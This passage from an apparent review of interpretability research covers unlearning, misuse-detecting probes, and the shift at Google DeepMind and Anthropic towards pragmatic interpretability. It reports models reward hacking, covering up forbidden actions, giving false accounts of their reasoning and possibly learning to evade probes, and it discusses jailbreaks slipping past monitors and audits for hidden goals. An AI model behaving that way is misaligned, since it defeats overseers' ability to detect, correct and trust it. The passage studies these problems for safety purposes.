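Shone and Dunlap's last case study examined unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous material. The usual test is whether the model gets worse at questions on the subject. They used public models that others had trained to forget hacking knowledge, as measured by the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark.

A low score can mean either that a model has lost the facts or that it still has them but has learned to recognise the subject and give bad answers whenever it comes up. Suppose that each question has four options and accuracy falls from 60% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Both explanations would fit, but in the second case anyone who could disable the recognition step would recover the knowledge.

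Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to work in the second way. The methods whose effects extended beyond the exact training text seemed to rely on something like a backdoor triggered by the hazardous subject. The finding is useful because the benchmark score alone can't distinguish the two cases. It matters most for open models, since people who download the weights can modify them.

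### Probes in commercial models

Probes are the most widely used product of research on model internals, and one of the simplest. Developers now run them on live conversations to detect misuse. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Finetuning only the model's last layer worked better, beating separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

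Probes are especially useful as a first stage. Suppose a thorough classifier uses 25% as much computing power as the model it protects. If a probe selects the most suspicious 4% of conversations and the classifier checks only those, the added computing falls from 25% to about 1%. However, a harmful conversation that the probe misses never reaches the classifier.

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes systems of this kind from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's system reads every layer, checks both the user's message and the reply, and screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's system reads one middle layer, checks only the user's message, and screens for cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks still got past every method in the Google DeepMind study more than 1% of the time.

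Both systems look for harmful users, not for a model with harmful aims of its own. Monitoring the model is harder because, if developers reward it for responses that don't set off a probe, it may learn to misbehave in a way the probe can't detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) nevertheless reports progress on detecting reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect that signal as the model works. Given Goodfire's commercial interest, independent tests of these probes would be valuable.

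### Google DeepMind changes course

After its negative results in March 2025, the Google DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, it announced a broader shift in its main aim, from near-complete reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives three main reasons. First, the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. SAEs still left large errors, models compensated for ablated parts, and inherently readable models showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for commercial use. Second, newer models showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. Third, most existing techniques worked poorly on this behaviour, because it often involves long written reasoning and many steps of tool use, while a circuit usually explains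 one token.

The team also thought it had measured its work badly. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, without knowing how low the error had to be to be useful. It now wants each project to succeed at a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. It recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

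In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs are still good at suggesting explanations researchers hadn't thought of, but that probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This fits the evidence fairly well. SAEs did worse than other methods when the target was harmful intent or a named concept, but they helped researchers look for an unknown objective and for the unexplained cause of emergent misalignment.

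### Anthropic follows a year later

Anthropic had been the leading supporter of the more ambitious programme. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had also changed its priorities substantially over the past year. The team had mainly worked towards a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to the basic science of how models think and generalise.

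Google DeepMind had stressed disappointing progress, whereas Lindsey's first reasons are about urgent need. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but this may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more reasoning happens inside the model, monitors have to read activations as well.

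Models have also caused real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. After an incident, investigators need to know what led the model to act, and the model's own account may be false, as Claude's was when it explained how it did addition. Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability. It is also narrower than explaining a whole model, because investigators already have the action and the text that came before it.

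### The case for continuing

Some researchers still think full reverse engineering is worth pursuing. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed, so requiring results within ten years would exclude the most important work. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The history of science includes both kinds of progress, and we can't tell from it which kind this field needs.

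A more specific argument is an analogy with debugging. A programmer who doesn't understand a program can change it until the symptom disappears, but the same fault may then cause a different symptom. In the unlearning results, for example, the test score fell but the knowledge seems to have remained. On this view, simple methods do well on today's tasks because researchers choose tasks whose answers they can check, and understanding will matter most for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

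Cammarata also disputes that the ambitious goal is out of reach. If networks are not tangled in the way researchers feared, some of the disappointing results are due to the dictionaries rather than the networks. AI agents can also now run far more experiments on neurons than people could. This is a reasonable argument for trying again, but readable neurons have so far only matched trained methods at steering and have usually done worse at detection.

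The Google DeepMind team accepts that ambitious interpretability work should continue as one approach among several, but wants to judge it, like any other method, by its results on useful tasks. In a small example of such a result, researchers used a circuit in one of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers to predict a mistake with long lists before they had seen it. Nobody has yet used a circuit to predict a dangerous behaviour in a leading model.

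### Can an audit rule out a dangerous goal?

One early hope for the field was to certify that a model has no dangerous goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the programme probably dead and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Another commenter on the Google DeepMind post had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* because of similar doubts, and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

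Finding evidence of a goal is much easier than proving that none exists. A single latent, confirmed by intervention, can help to show that a model was deceiving someone. To rule out deception, researchers would have to account for everything the model computes, including what an SAE fails to reconstruct and the cases a general latent misses because a narrower one has absorbed them. The Google DeepMind team therefore aims to investigate particular suspicious actions rather than prove that a model is safe.

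A clean audit can still lower the probability of a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that an audit finds such goals 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.25}{0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.90} \approx 2.7\%.$$

Lowering it to 0.1% would require an audit that misses fewer than 1% of dangerous goals. To show with 95% confidence that an audit is that reliable, researchers would need about 300 successes in a row on models with planted hidden goals, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Marks and colleagues had only four teams audit one model. Even 300 successes would be convincing only if the planted goals were as hard to find as a goal that a model had developed by itself and was trying to hide.
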